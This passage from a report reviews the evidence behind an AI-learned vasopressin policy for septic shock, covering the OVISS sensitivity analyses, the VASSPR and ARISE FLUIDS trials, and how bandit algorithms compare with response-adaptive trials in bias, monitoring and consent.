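$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{odds ratio}}}.$$

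An odds ratio of 0.81 gives $R=1.11$ and $E=1.46$. A factor that raised both the chance that treatment departed from the rule and the risk of death by 46% could therefore account for the whole association. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives $E=1.27$, so a weaker factor could make the result non-significant. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors drained or removed it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

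They also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This interval is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as the main result of 0.81, since 1/0.81 is 1.23, which lies within it.

The result also depended on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer significant. It was also not significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. These choices change the learned rule, so the tests do not all evaluate the same treatment. But a hospital would have to pick one version, and would find little reason in the records to prefer the one with the best result.

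Three simple rules did worse than the doctors: starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours into shock. All three start the drug only once the patient is very ill. The study did not compare the learned rule with a low fixed threshold, so even if the benefit is real, it might come simply from giving more patients the drug. If so, a hospital could use a one-line protocol instead of a program.

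Other record studies show that such associations can be unstable. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. This gap of 22 percentage points is far larger than anything the major fluid trials have found, so confounding is a more likely explanation than the threshold. Among the 57 patients treated outside the protocol, atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, was more common in those who started the drug early than in those who did not get it on time (47% compared with 13%). The early group had only 19 patients, so this is weak evidence that earlier use may cause harm. A review, *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock*, found lower mortality with early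 use in observational studies, but the benefit it reports from randomised trials is less need for kidney replacement therapy.

### The randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), a news article of 19 November, reports a randomised trial in *JAMA* in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. The trial is very probably VASSPR, because the article is datelined Salt Lake City, where VASSPR's sponsor, Intermountain Health, has its headquarters, and the trial's registry entry (Intermountain Health, 2024) listed July 2026 as the expected end of the main data collection.

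PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a comparison of two thresholds for adding vasopressin. Doctors add it when the combined dose of other vasopressors, in norepinephrine equivalents, reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. Thirteen American hospitals switched between the strategies every month in a randomised order. The plan was to enrol 2,050 patients over 18 months and compare deaths from any cause within 28 days. Doctors could depart from the assigned strategy for any patient.

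VASSPR compares two dose thresholds for starting vasopressin, so it does not test the OVISS rule, which also takes into account organ failure, lactate and the time since the onset of shock. The higher threshold, 0.4, is close to the median dose at which doctors in the OVISS records started vasopressin, and the lower one is below the rule's median of 0.20. A quarter of the rule's recommended starts came at doses below 0.08, when VASSPR's early strategy would still wait. Another quarter came above 0.45, when even the late strategy would already have called for vasopressin. Fewer than half of the rule's starts therefore fell between the two thresholds.

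The trial is evidence against the simplest explanation of the OVISS result, that starting vasopressin at lower doses saves many lives, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely doctors followed the strategies. Taken literally, an odds ratio of 0.81 in every hour would reduce mortality from 40%, about the rate in the OVISS test data, to about 34%. With 2,050 patients and full adherence, a trial would have about 80% power to detect that difference, ignoring the precision lost by assigning whole hospitals. If departures from the strategies halved the difference to three points, the power would fall to about 30%, and a neutral result would be only weak evidence against an effect of that size.

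The learned rule may still find the right patients for early vasopressin when a fixed threshold does not. Testing this would require randomising patients among the rule, a low threshold and usual care. Without the low-threshold group, researchers could not separate the value of learning from the value of giving more vasopressin. A bandit should therefore include the low-threshold protocol as an arm, and it should not use the OVISS estimate as a lower bound on the rule's benefit.

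### Whole strategies with similar results

The ARISE FLUIDS trial, published in June 2026, compared two strategies that differ in much the same way as the policies on a shortlist might. About 1,000 patients with septic shock received either restricted fluids and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors, starting in the emergency department and continuing for at least six and up to 24 hours. The early vasopressor strategy did not increase the main outcome, the number of days each patient spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days.

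This outcome measures more than survival, because a patient who lives but spends two months in hospital scores lower than one who goes home after a week. It is therefore not directly comparable with the mortality differences of 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points in CLASSIC and CLOVERS. In all three trials, large changes in the balance between fluids and vasopressors produced no clear average benefit. Differences in outcome between similar strategies are therefore likely to be small, and a bandit would probably need a long search to choose among them.

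None of these trials proves that the strategies are equivalent. With 80% survival and 500 patients per group, a trial has 80% power to detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Fitting the strategy to the patient might still help, although nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that an AI-learned sepsis policy can do this.

### Bandits and response-adaptive trials

A response-adaptive randomised trial also shifts patients towards treatments that seem to work better, but it still assigns each patient's treatment at random. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, began with severe pneumonia and later added COVID-19. It is a platform trial, so researchers can add and drop treatments under one continuing protocol. It tests several kinds of treatment at once, and the same patient can take part in a comparison of antibiotics and another of steroids. At scheduled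 analyses, a statistical model updates the probability that each treatment is the best, and the trial can use these probabilities to adjust the odds of assignment. When a probability passes a threshold set in advance, the researchers stop that comparison and publish the result. One such result, reported in 2021, was that two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab, improved outcomes in critically ill patients with COVID-19.

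UCB and conservative UCB assign treatments predictably. In the earlier example with $\alpha=0.02$, the first 49 patients receive standard care and patient 50 receives the candidate. A doctor who knows this could hold back a very sick patient and enrol a healthier one instead, which would make the candidate look better than it is. A hospital can prevent this by drawing each assignment at random, with probabilities that keep the expected loss within the limit, and hiding the result until the patient is enrolled.

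Shifting the assignment odds creates another bias if patients change over time. Suppose two policies are equally good, but survival is 75% among the first 1,000 patients and 85% among the next 1,000, because winter has ended. The learner splits the first group equally and, after a lucky start for policy A, assigns A to 80% of the second group. Overall survival is 81.2% under A and 77.9% under B, because a larger share of A's patients arrived in the better season. Comparing patients only within the same period removes the bias, which is easy if the odds change at a few scheduled analyses but hard if they change after every patient.

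An 80:20 split needs 56% more patients than an equal split to reach the same precision. A conservative learner that gives a candidate policy to one patient in 50 needs about 13 times as many as an equal split. The limit on harm therefore delays the answer, and later patients receive the worse treatment for longer.

Trials and bandits handle repeated checks of the data differently. Testing at the 5% level five times raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%, so trials plan a limited number of analyses and set stricter thresholds for each. In VICTAS, a trial of vitamin C, thiamine and steroids in sepsis, the monitoring board reviewed the results after 200, 300, 400 and 500 patients and scheduled its next analysis at 1,000. The confidence bounds in conservative UCB hold at all times, so a hospital could check them after every patient, but they are wide as a result. They also provide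 no stopping rule, so the algorithm keeps assigning patients until someone decides the evidence is sufficient. The protocol should state in advance what evidence would be enough.

A bandit would need an independent monitoring board as much as a trial does. The algorithm responds only to the outcome it was built to count, so if that is survival, it will not react to a run of amputations, a faulty blood pressure sensor or doctors who have stopped following one of the policies. A board can look at all of these and suspend a policy that still satisfies the conservative constraint. The board should also keep the current assignment probabilities from the treating doctors. Doctors who learn that four out of five patients now receive policy A can infer that A is ahead and may refuse to use B.

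Consent is difficult in any trial of septic shock, because many patients are too ill to give it. Depending on the country, a relative may decide, or researchers may ask the patient after treatment has begun. XP2 includes patients unless they have opted out of having their data used for research, which is reasonable for an observational study. Opt-out consent would not be enough if a program chose the treatment. VASSPR compared two strategies that doctors already used and let them depart from either. An untested learned policy lacks the safeguard of prior use, and letting doctors depart from it weakens the comparison.

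In an ordinary trial, researchers can tell a family that the patient has an equal chance of each treatment. In an adaptive study, the odds depend on when the patient arrives, and early patients are treated when the least is known about the candidate policies. If the study limits total loss across patients, the family would also need to know how much the study could lower the patient's chance of survival, because that limit does not cap the loss for any one patient.
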